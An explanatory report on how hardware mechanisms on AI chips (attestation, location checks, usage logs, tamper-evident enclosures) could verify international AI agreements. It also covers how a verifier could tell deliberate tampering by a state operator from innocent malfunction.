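# Telling tampering from malfunction in hardware that verifies how AI chips are used

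## How chips could verify an AI agreement, and why a bad signal is ambiguous

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into or attached to an AI chip that report on or restrict its use. Researchers have proposed them as a way for states to check one another's compliance with an agreement on AI development. The model is nuclear safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines inspections, remote surveillance and accounts of nuclear material to check that states use it only for peaceful purposes. A chip with such a mechanism would routinely send signals, such as a signed statement that its software is unaltered. Most of these signals would show no problem, but when a check fails or an alarm goes off, the parties have to work out whether a part broke or somebody cheated.

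### What an agreement could limit

The simplest rule is a ceiling on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines a compute threshold as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible; an agreement could express it as a total or as a processing speed. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and places extra duties on its developer. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. A regulator may be able to accept self-reported figures from domestic developers,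 but rival states probably could not accept them from each other.

The parties to an agreement would limit compute as a proxy for dangerous capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a threshold on pre-training compute because a better rule, requiring international approval of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), is hard to specify while the understanding of AI safety remains underdeveloped. Other rules are possible. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, lists properties of a training run that a monitor could establish, such as the kind of data, the share of training by reinforcement learning, and the finished model's scores on benchmark tests. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree to common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of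 how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. A verifier checking such a limit would need evidence about the model itself as well as a count of operations.

Little of this is visible from outside. Satellites can find a large data centre, but their images do not show what the chips are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Power readings alone are not enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Shavit notes that training a beneficial model takes the same hardware as training a criminal one, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state cannot reliably learn such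 details without the cooperation of the state it is checking.

Cooperating by giving an inspector full access would also reveal trade secrets and perhaps military ones. A trusted third party could inspect everything and report only a verdict, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, doubt that the major powers would find one they all trusted. They propose using a mechanism on the chip instead. Chips also suit verification better than the other ingredients of AI. As O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas hardware is physical and comes from very few companies.

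All these schemes involve an operator, the party whose chips are monitored (called the "prover" in the technical literature), and a verifier, the state or body that checks the operator's compliance. In an agreement between the United States and China, each state would be both operator and verifier. Shavit assumes that the operator is a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it can still appear compliant.

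### Four mechanisms

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and about the firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) and settings it is running. Nvidia's H100 already has the basic parts. Nvidia fuses keys into each chip at manufacture, and the chip accepts only signed firmware when it starts and can produce a report for another processor to verify. The verifier compares the report with a known-good reference value. Nvidia sells this function to cloud customers who want assurance about machines they share with strangers. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, described it as a foundation for governance. A chip could also use the same hardware to answer timed challenges from servers at known places, which would put an upper limit on its distance from them.

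Usage logs record what a chip computed. In Shavit's scheme, the firmware occasionally copies the part of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) held in the chip's memory. The verifier sees only a hash of this snapshot, a short digital fingerprint that does not reveal the content. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors pick a random sample of chips, and the operator must supply the matching transcript for each logged hash. The two sides then repeat the training from the transcript on computers that both trust, a step called recomputation, and check whether it produces the logged snapshot. Other designs collect the record with devices on the data centre's network cables, so that nobody has to trust the chip's firmware.

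A tamper-evident enclosure protects the other mechanisms from physical interference by leaving a detectable mark when someone opens or alters the device. A device can also have tamper response, meaning that it reacts automatically to tampering. Petrie and colleagues put the AI chip in a secure enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which checks what passes between the chip and the outside world. If sensors detect an intrusion, the device wipes its secrets, including the private key it uses to sign its claims. It can optionally also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. A device without its key can no longer attest to anything, so a false alarm in the enclosure would also reach the verifier as a failed attestation.

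Usage limits restrict the chip directly. Aarne, Fist and Withers were among those who proposed chips that need periodic authorisation, in a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In the "offline licensing" scheme of Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a chip whose licence expires drops to 1% of its computing performance. They also proposed a "fixed set", in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a preauthorised group of other chips, too few for a very large training run. A 2025 design by James Petrie spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which counts down a usage allowance and stops its part of the circuitry when the allowance runs out. The guarantee processor could also block a chip whose owner has not installed a firmware update within, say, three months.

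Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. "Near-term" means engineers could build it without new fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means it is plausible but lacks a working prototype.

| Mechanism | Typical bad signal | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | No signed report, or a report that does not match the reference value | Near-term where it builds on existing commercial features; requires R&D to withstand a state with physical access |
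| Usage log | A gap, or an entry that recomputation does not reproduce | Requires R&D |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | A broken seal, an alarm or an erased key | Requires R&D |
| Usage limit | A chip that stops when it should run, or runs when it should stop | Requires R&D for licences and off-switches; speculative for limits on traffic between chips |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, while those available now are mostly administrative, such as cloud billing records, or rely on people, such as physical inspection. The 2024 CNAS report estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, and that enough chips in use would carry them four years after that. Harack and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation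 today but could after five years of serious effort, with special verification hardware in the data centres and a neutral facility for confidential checks. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other authors, say only that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

These judgements are based on published designs. Of the four, only commercial attestation has a service record that could show how often it fails, and no adversarial state is known to have had a reason to attack any of them. People who draft agreements seem to have taken this lack of evidence into account. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and four include verification on the chip.

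As of late November 2026, there is no sign of a binding AI agreement with hardware verification. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to open a channel for AI incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

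### One failed check, three possible causes

A bad signal from any of the four mechanisms can have three kinds of cause. A malfunction is an unintended failure during use. A supply-chain defect is an unintended flaw already in the device on delivery. Tampering is deliberate interference with the mechanism by the operator or anyone else, so a flaw that a saboteur plants at the factory counts as tampering even though it arrives with the chip. A failed check, gap or alarm is an unexplained signal until somebody establishes its cause.

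Suppose a chip in a monitored data centre passes its attestation check one evening and fails it the next morning. The report still carries a valid signature, but the measurement no longer matches the reference value. Cosmic radiation may have flipped a bit in the memory that holds the firmware. A memory cell that was weak when the chip left the factory may have failed after eight months. Or somebody may have loaded altered firmware overnight so that the chip would leave a training run out of its log.

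The verifier gets the same evidence whether a chip has malfunctioned or been tampered with. A measurement is a hash, and even the smallest change in a hash's input gives an unrelated output, so the size of a mismatch doesn't show whether one bit is wrong or the firmware has been completely rewritten. A missing signed report is also ambiguous. The chip's security circuit may have died, a faulty sensor may have triggered the tamper response and erased the key, or someone may have opened the enclosure. To tell these apart, the verifier needs other evidence, such as the device itself, the data centre's access records or the behaviour of other chips from the same batch.

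Even proof of tampering would not show who did it. The operator is the obvious suspect, but an outside saboteur might want the agreement to fail, or a verifier might want an alarm that forces the operator to open its records. In their design for the guarantee processor, Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper-detection circuits entirely separate from the processor so that nobody can set them off remotely.

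An operator who means to cheat will also prefer methods that resemble a fault. It can practise in private on copies of the monitoring equipment, then use only the attacks whose traces look accidental. Because a cheater can create some of the ambiguity this way, better components would reduce it but not eliminate it.

This puts the verifier in a dilemma. Deterrence depends on the likelihood of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught. If the verifier accepts malfunction as an explanation whenever it is plausible, an operator can always plead malfunction and face almost no penalty, however good the detection is. Treating every anomaly as a violation fails faster. O'Gara and colleagues note that developers typically train frontier systems on more than 100,000 H100s. If each chip gave one false alarm in a hundred years on average, a figure chosen only for illustration, a cluster of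 that size would still produce nearly three a day, and no agreement would survive that many accusations against an innocent party. The assessments of Iraqi weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion are the usual warning about what can follow when governments read ambiguous technical indicators with too much confidence.

Tests before deployment can reduce the ambiguity by showing which false alarms are typical and what causes them. To resolve the rest, the operator and the verifier need to agree in advance on a procedure in which each step requires more disclosure and further investigation, and which reliably ends in a finding of technical error or malice. Researchers working on verification between rival states have called for such a procedure but have not yet written it, partly because what an investigation may involve (who may enter the building, who takes the chip away, how much of the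 operator's data investigators may read) is as much a political question as a technical one.

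## Failed attestations and unanswered location checks

Because attestation is already in commercial use, its innocent failures are better documented than those of the other mechanisms. The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9334, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as an informational document, not a standard. In the RATS model, an attester produces evidence about itself. A verifier checks that evidence against reference values and against endorsements, in which a manufacturer vouches for the attester's keys. A relying party then acts on the result. The RATS "verifier" is usually software. Under an AI agreement, the state that checks compliance would be the relying party, and the verifier would be a service that this state runs or at least trusts.

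Nvidia fills most of these roles for its own graphics processing units (GPUs). It makes the chip, certifies its key, publishes the reference values and runs a cloud service that compares them with the evidence, according to its *Architecture Overview*. That suits a hospital that rents chips from a cloud provider. But under an agreement between the United States and China, an American company would be deciding which measurements counted as correct on both sides, and which mismatches had an innocent explanation.

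### Attestation step by step

Nvidia fuses a private key into each H100 at the factory so the chip can sign statements. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the matching public key, according to Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software. Anyone with the public key can check the signatures.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that once the GPU has accepted its signed firmware at start-up, the hardware keeps that firmware from changing until the next reset. The GPU also hashes the firmware during start-up and later reports these hashes as its measurements.

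To request a report, the checking software sends the GPU a random number, or nonce, which Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* specifies as 32 bytes long. The GPU returns a signed report containing its measurements and the nonce. Because the nonce is new each time, the operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one.

The software then checks the signature and the chain of five certificates that links the GPU's key to Nvidia. It queries Nvidia's revocation service to see whether the company has withdrawn any of the certificates. Finally, it fetches the reference values and compares them with the measurements. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to its reference-value service, the company generates a new set of values with each version of the driver (the software through which the computer controls the GPU) and of the VBIOS (the firmware that starts the GPU). A failure at any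 of these steps can be innocent or deliberate.

| Step | Innocent causes of failure | What the failure would mean if deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Key and signature | Damaged key storage, corrupted data or a software bug | Someone erased the key, or a device without a genuine key is answering in the chip's place |
| Start-up | Corrupted firmware in storage | Someone tried to load altered firmware |
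| Random challenge | Software matched a report with the wrong request, or the driver timed out | Someone replayed an old report |
| Certificates | Expired certificate, wrong clock or faulty driver | Someone presented a forged certificate or one from another device |
| Revocation check | Unreachable server or outdated login | Someone blocked the connection to hide a revocation |
| Reference values | Unlisted firmware version, missing reference file or a GPU in developer mode | Someone loaded old firmware with a known flaw, or got altered firmware past the start-up check |

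Nvidia's guide lists "corruption, tampering, or a software bug" as possible reasons why a signature does not verify. Most of the errors in the guide have more to do with the surrounding system than with the chip. Of the 44 numbered errors, 18 concern the reference files, such as when the software cannot download a file or check its signature. In those cases the software never compares the GPU's firmware with the reference, so the error provides no evidence about the firmware. The guide does not give the frequency of any error, so it cannot be used to estimate a base rate.

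A GPU won't run firmware that fails its signature check at start-up, whether the firmware has become corrupted or somebody has tried to modify it. In either case, the verifier would probably see a missing report. If the verifier instead receives a valid report with the wrong measurements, Nvidia's signature check should already have excluded altered firmware, so the likeliest explanations are a genuine version that is not on the verifier's list, a legitimate change to the hardware, or an attacker who has defeated the start-up check. An attacker could also load an old version that Nvidia signed in order to exploit a flaw in it, though an administrator might load the same version to fix a compatibility problem.

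Wrong clocks and expired certificates can cause failures across a whole data centre. In the sample exchange in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the revocation service's answer is valid for 24 hours, so a server whose clock is two days wrong would treat a valid answer as expired or not yet valid. The certificate behind that sample answer expired on 31 October 2026. Unless Nvidia had replaced it, any software that checked dates properly would have rejected new answers from the next day.

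Routine administration can also make attestation fail on working chips. According to Nvidia's *Releases*, on 5 August 2025 the company changed the login format of the revocation service in a way that was incompatible with older software. Nvidia also announced that from 15 August it would slow down requests without an access key. An operator who missed either notice could have seen attestation fail or time out.

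Some sensitive data centres have no internet connection. Even a local checker normally needs Nvidia's servers for reference values and certificate revocation status. The parties to an agreement could keep copies of this data inside the building, though they would then learn of revocations late. Otherwise the verifier would have to accept time-outs as normal, and an operator could hide a revoked certificate by disconnecting the network.

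### What commercial remedies leave out

For many errors, Nvidia advises running the check again, then trying another driver version, then reporting the problem to Nvidia. Repeating a check is a good way to identify a temporary fault, but it also helps a cheating operator who needs altered firmware for only an hour. That operator can fail one check, restart the GPU with the approved firmware and pass the next. A verifier should therefore keep the record of the first failure, repeat the check within minutes and, if the GPU restarted in between, ask the operator why.

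If measurements still do not match on a GPU that is in production mode and has supported software, Nvidia advises the customer to stop using the system and find a replacement that passes. This solves the customer's problem without anyone having to know the cause, but it would be a poor rule for an agreement because the replaced GPU is the main evidence. The operator should have to take the GPU out of service and keep it where inspectors can examine it.

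The commercial design is also meant for a different adversary. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service from the threats it covers. A cloud customer can accept this because it will notice if its provider cuts off a GPU and can go elsewhere. An operator under an agreement owns the building, holds the chips and controls their power and network connections, so the attacks Nvidia excludes are the ones this operator could most easily carry out.

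### A repair that failed the integrity check

Nvidia has documented one case in which legitimate maintenance made attestation fail. One channel of a GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory next to the processor, may become faulty. On certain GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Nvidia's diagnostics can permanently disable the faulty channel by programming fuses. The GPU then works normally and the owner does not have to return it. But Nvidia warned in an advisory that the repair changes the measurements. Drivers older than version r550.127.05 did not recognise the change as legitimate, so a repaired GPU could fail with a measurement mismatch, the same kind of error that altered firmware would produce.

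An owner who followed the general troubleshooting advice might have replaced a sound GPU. Nvidia's advisory instead asks owners to update the driver and, in the meantime, to refer their security teams to the advisory. The update is also a useful test, because a mismatch caused by the repair should disappear with the new driver, while altered firmware should still fail. However, an operator could quietly restore the original firmware during the update. The test would be more convincing if operators had to declare each repair when it happened, so that the verifier could compare a later failure with an existing record. The advisory does not say how many GPUs were affected.

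Ordinary computers have had this problem on a larger scale. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Microsoft Windows, can withhold the decryption key and ask for a recovery key if the computer's start-up measurements have changed. After a monthly security update in July 2024, some PCs started up to the recovery screen although nobody had tampered with them. Microsoft acknowledged the fault and corrected it in the August update. Users could look up a key and carry on. If the same thing happened under an agreement, thousands of chips might fail their checks on the same morning, and the verifier would have to find out quickly whether they had all received the same update.

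### Results between pass and fail

A verifier that receives only "pass" or "fail" lacks much of the information that could explain a failure. Real schemes record more. For example, version 3.0 of the results format in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* has one overall true-or-false result and 31 more detailed entries, including whether the nonce matched, whether the software could fetch the reference files and whether debugging was enabled. The format can report a certificate as valid, expired, invalid or revoked, and it has a warning for a certificate that Nvidia has put on hold.

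Telling an expired certificate from a revoked one matters for attribution. A certificate expires because a date has passed, which is no evidence against the operator. It is revoked when Nvidia withdraws it, perhaps after a key leaked, and the verifier should ask why. Version 2.0 combined expiry, revocation and other certificate problems in a single true-or-false entry. The first version of Nvidia's remote service was more helpful in one respect, because it listed which measurements did not match, along with the expected and actual values. The 3.0 list has no such entry. A verifier would want that information because it shows which measurement changed, though not how much of the firmware did. A mismatch where a known repair would cause one is less worrying than a mismatch anywhere else.

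Intel's attestation service for its server processors also reports whether a platform is up to date, out of date, revoked, or in need of a configuration change or extra protection in software. AMD's signed reports include firmware version numbers, and the customer decides how old a version to accept. An IETF draft on attestation results proposes a common scale with the tiers "affirming", "warning", "contraindicated" and "none", which is for when the checker reaches no conclusion. The "none" tier includes malfunctions of the checker itself, which an agreement should not count against the operator.

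With graded results, an agreement could attach a different consequence to each grade. An operator with outdated firmware might have two weeks to update it, while a revoked certificate would prompt questions the same day. But an operator who means to cheat will aim for the failure with the mildest consequence. Even failures graded as harmless therefore need a time limit, after which the verifier treats them as unexplained.

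Passing attestation does not prove compliance, because attackers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors, and anyone with a copied key can sign false reports.

### Why delay can prove nearness but not distance

Attestation by itself reveals nothing about where a chip is, but the same key makes a location check possible. A server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to return. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

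distance in kilometres ≤ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and a chip replies within 5 milliseconds. At 100 kilometres per millisecond, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. That excludes Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, so a cautious verifier would use 150 kilometres per millisecond. The chip would still have to be within 750 kilometres.

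If a chip takes 40 milliseconds to reply, it could be in Hong Kong, or it could be in the next building behind an overloaded router. Any delay makes the chip look further away. Many delays have innocent causes, such as a damaged cable that forces traffic onto a longer route, but an operator can also add delay on purpose. A slow reply therefore doesn't show how far away the chip is, although a fast one does prove that it is near.

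This asymmetry makes some false alarms easier to clear up than most other bad signals. The verifier can repeat the challenge many times and keep only the fastest reply, because congestion can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. One quick reply in a thousand is enough. If every reply is slow, the verifier may need a nearer landmark.

Such a system would be inexpensive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites an estimate of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips.

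Avellar and Grunewald also describe ways to evade the check. An operator could use dedicated fibre and fast connections to make a distant chip look nearer than it would over ordinary internet routes. This would deceive a verifier who calibrated the test to typical internet delays, but not one who relied only on the speed of light. An attacker who took control of a landmark could falsify the measurements. The check also assumes that the key is still inside the chip. If the key were copied, a computer in Singapore could answer for a GPU that had left the country.

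Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware characteristics, so that a stolen key would not be enough to impersonate it. In small-scale tests, their proof of concept recognised GPUs it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy.

The result is promising, but a small test cannot show how often the method would raise false alarms in a large fleet. If a test of 100 GPUs produced no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual rule of thumb. In a fleet of 100,000, up to 3,000 untampered GPUs might then fail to match their own fingerprints. A fingerprint could also change with age or after a repair such as disabling a memory channel, and the check would then add a new kind of unexplained signal. Tests that followed the same GPUs through months of heavy use would show whether this happens.

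### Chips that do not answer

A GPU in a crate or a warehouse has no power or network connection, so, as Avellar and Grunewald note, a delay-based check cannot detect diversion between export and installation. Once in service, a GPU may fail to respond because it has broken, the server is down for maintenance, a firewall rule has changed, the landmark is out of order, or someone has sold the GPU. Hardware failure alone would regularly produce such cases. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year, equivalent to 450 a year in a fleet of 100,000.

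Sending more challenges does not help here, because neither a dead chip nor a smuggled one will respond. The verifier has to look for the chip by other means. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay checks first, then video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. They also propose that the US export-control agency pick chips at random and require their owners to send them to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The same requirement would work well for chips that do not respond. An operator can ship a dead GPU as easily as a working one, but an operator who has sold the GPU abroad will struggle to produce it in two days.

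The verifier would still have to confirm that the returned object was the right GPU. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. A non-working replica looks much like a genuine server that has broken. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using serial numbers only as a first screen, then powering on the chip and confirming its identity by attestation. A broken GPU cannot attest, so checking a claim that an unresponsive chip is broken requires examining the hardware more closely.

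### Location checks in law and in use

Governments want location checks mainly to catch chip smuggling, and the first large deployments will probably serve export controls. AI agreements may use them later, if at all. In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced AI processors and notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In November, The Korea Times reported that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December, negotiators cleared it for the final version after the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed,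 according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act was not yet law then, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act leaves much of the method open. Avellar and Grunewald quote wording that requires "mechanisms that implement location verification". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House committee passed, which allows a "chip security mechanism" to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, reads this as allowing the Commerce Department to choose one of about four options, including delay-based checks. The department would have up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that enables "reliable verification of whether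 the product has been illegally diverted".

As introduced in May 2025, the bill would also have required licensed exporters to report credible information that somebody had tampered with a chip or tried to, including by disabling or spoofing the location check. Exporters would have to decide when a fault becomes credible information. An exporter who reported every silent GPU would send the government a flood of hardware failures, while one who waited for proof would report almost nothing, since silence alone doesn't prove tampering. The Commerce Department could help by specifying how long a chip may go without answering and what the exporter must check before reporting.

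On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool, introduced in 2025, already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

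Fleet Intelligence uses an open-source program on the customer's servers to send readings to Nvidia's cloud service. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it works with Hopper GPUs but adds cryptographic attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For an H100, which is a Hopper GPU, Nvidia would receive readings from a server the customer controls, without the chip's signature. If the readings stop, the program may have crashed or an administrator may have removed it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty for customers who do not comply. Nvidia also has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

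Even so, a system of this size could show how often healthy GPUs stop reporting under ordinary conditions, if Nvidia recorded each interruption and the cause later found. That base rate is not yet known, and the drafters of an agreement would need it to decide how many non-reporting chips to tolerate. Nvidia would have to publish the figures, or at least share them with governments, and so far it has announced no plan to do so.

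### False statements and silence

Computer scientists who design networks of machines that do not trust one another have long treated a wrong answer and a missing answer as different kinds of evidence. In PeerReview, a system that Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel published in 2007, each machine signs its messages and keeps a log that other machines audit. If a machine signs two contradictory statements, or its log shows that it did not follow the agreed program, the auditors can expose it by giving the signed records to anyone who wants to check them. If it fails to respond, they can only suspect it until it answers. They may suspect a correctly working machine for a while, but they can never expose it.

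The designers had good reason not to treat a missing reply as proof of tampering. On a network with no upper limit on delays, a crashed machine is indistinguishable from a very slow one, however long the others wait. A verifier's deadline for replies is a practical choice about when to start investigating, and missing it does not by itself mean that anyone has tampered with the chip.

Signed evidence may also leave the cause of a failure unclear. In PeerReview, exposure proves that a machine departed from its program, which either a bug or an attack can cause. Similarly, a signed attestation report with the wrong measurements lets the verifier prove to third countries that the mismatch occurred, but not why. Some contradictions are much harder to explain innocently. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply signed with one key within 2 milliseconds, and a moment later a landmark in Frankfurt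 gets a reply signed with the same key just as quickly, no single chip can have sent both. Either somebody has copied the key, or the factory gave two chips the same one by mistake, and Nvidia could check its manufacturing records to rule out the mistake.

A careful cheater will prefer leaving a check unanswered to sending a false signature. An agreement can discourage this by requiring the operator to sign a declaration for every chip that misses its deadline, giving the chip's location and the reason it isn't answering. If the operator declares that a GPU is broken and in rack 14, inspectors can check, and if the GPU isn't there, the verifier has a signed false statement to show the other parties.

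## Usage logs with gaps or entries that do not reproduce

Attestation and location checks do not show what a chip has been computing, so the verifier needs a usage log. Entries in the log may be missing, or may not match when inspectors repeat the calculation. Large clusters regularly produce both faults without anybody cheating, and engineers have published enough figures to estimate how often.

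### Two ways to keep a log

In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware logs hashed snapshots of the model's weights. In every clock cycle, the firmware has a tiny chance of freezing the chip to take a snapshot. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in innocent weights beforehand. The operator stores the snapshot. The hash stays in memory that only the firmware can write to, or the chip signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.

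These snapshots can be rare because a large training run occupies many chips and a single incriminating snapshot is enough to expose it. Shavit's example assumes an average of one per chip every ten days. With a fleet of 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to examine about 770 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within 30 days.

A more recent approach leaves the chips unchanged and records their traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable, at the boundary between a data centre and the outside world. The tap hashes the content of the traffic in both directions and sends the verifier only the hashes. A passive splitter, in its simplest form two strands of glass fibre fused together, gives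 the operator the same light signal that the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that only the hashes are sent.

The operator has to keep the original data. Months later, the verifier can pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges will hit at least one false record with this probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

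With 3,200 challenges, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, regardless of total traffic.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a sealed facility inside the data centre for checking the data. The operator would enter the data along with a manifest, which lists the hashes that belong to each workload. The facility would contain at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster would check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and compare its verdict with the others'.

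Cankaya separates three ways this check can fail. If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the operator fails the challenge outright. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the parties investigate whether the operator described the workload falsely or something went wrong technically. If the clusters disagree with each other, they release no result and the parties again investigate. The verifier could also cause disagreements on purpose to learn about the operator's data, since each one leaks one bit. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance how many disagreements they will tolerate.

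A tap at the boundary records a deployed model's questions and answers, but not a training run that stays inside the building. To monitor training, the parties would need taps on the much faster internal network or a boundary around the whole training cluster. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat on-chip features and network taps as two of six largely independent layers of verification. They expect that on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but some taps could be fitted to chips already in use.

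### What a missing entry proves

To make omissions detectable, a chip or tap can number its entries and link them in a hash chain. Each entry then contains a hash of the one before:

*h<sub>n</sub>* = Hash(*h<sub>n−1</sub>*, *n*, entry *n*)

If the verifier holds entries 4,117 and 4,119 but not 4,118, then 4,118 must have existed, because 4,119 contains its hash. The operator cannot hide the gap without changing 4,119 and every later entry, and it cannot forge the device's signatures on them.

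The chain alone does not reveal deletions from the end of the log. If the operator deletes every entry after 4,117, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The device also needs a counter in permanent memory that only its firmware can increase. If the counter stands at 4,119, two entries are missing.

A gap in the log's numbering proves that something is missing but not why, because a failed disk, a lost message and a deliberate deletion all leave the same gap. The verifier can still learn something about the cause from the kind of gap.

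| What the verifier finds | What it proves | Innocent cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number is missing from the sequence | The device made an entry that the verifier does not have | Failed disk or lost message | Somebody deleted the entry |
| The numbers continue, but no entry covers a certain period | The device wrote nothing in that period | Crash, restart or maintenance | Somebody blocked the logging while the chip worked |
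| The numbering starts again from one | The device has lost its counter | Failed memory or a replaced part | Somebody reset the device to erase its history |
| The stored data does not match its hash | The data is not what the device recorded | Damaged storage | Somebody substituted other data |

Random snapshots make the second case harder to recognise. With one snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that a working chip makes none in 30 days is e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%. In a fleet of 100,000 working chips, about 5,000 would have no snapshots in any given month. It would be sensible to add a short signed entry at fixed intervals, containing only the time and the counter. The snapshots could stay random, and a chip that stopped logging would be noticeable within minutes.

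When a tap is involved, the splitter helps locate the fault because it sends both parties the same hashes. If the verifier's copy has a gap and the operator can supply the missing hashes with the tap's valid signature, the loss occurred on the verifier's side. If neither party has them, the tap or its connection to the splitter failed, or somebody interfered with one of them.

Power use provides another independent record. Baker and colleagues include power sensors among their six layers. If an operator attributes a 20-minute gap to a crash but the meter shows that the servers drew full power throughout, the explanation is probably false. The meter is less useful for short gaps than for long ones, because a restarting server also uses power.

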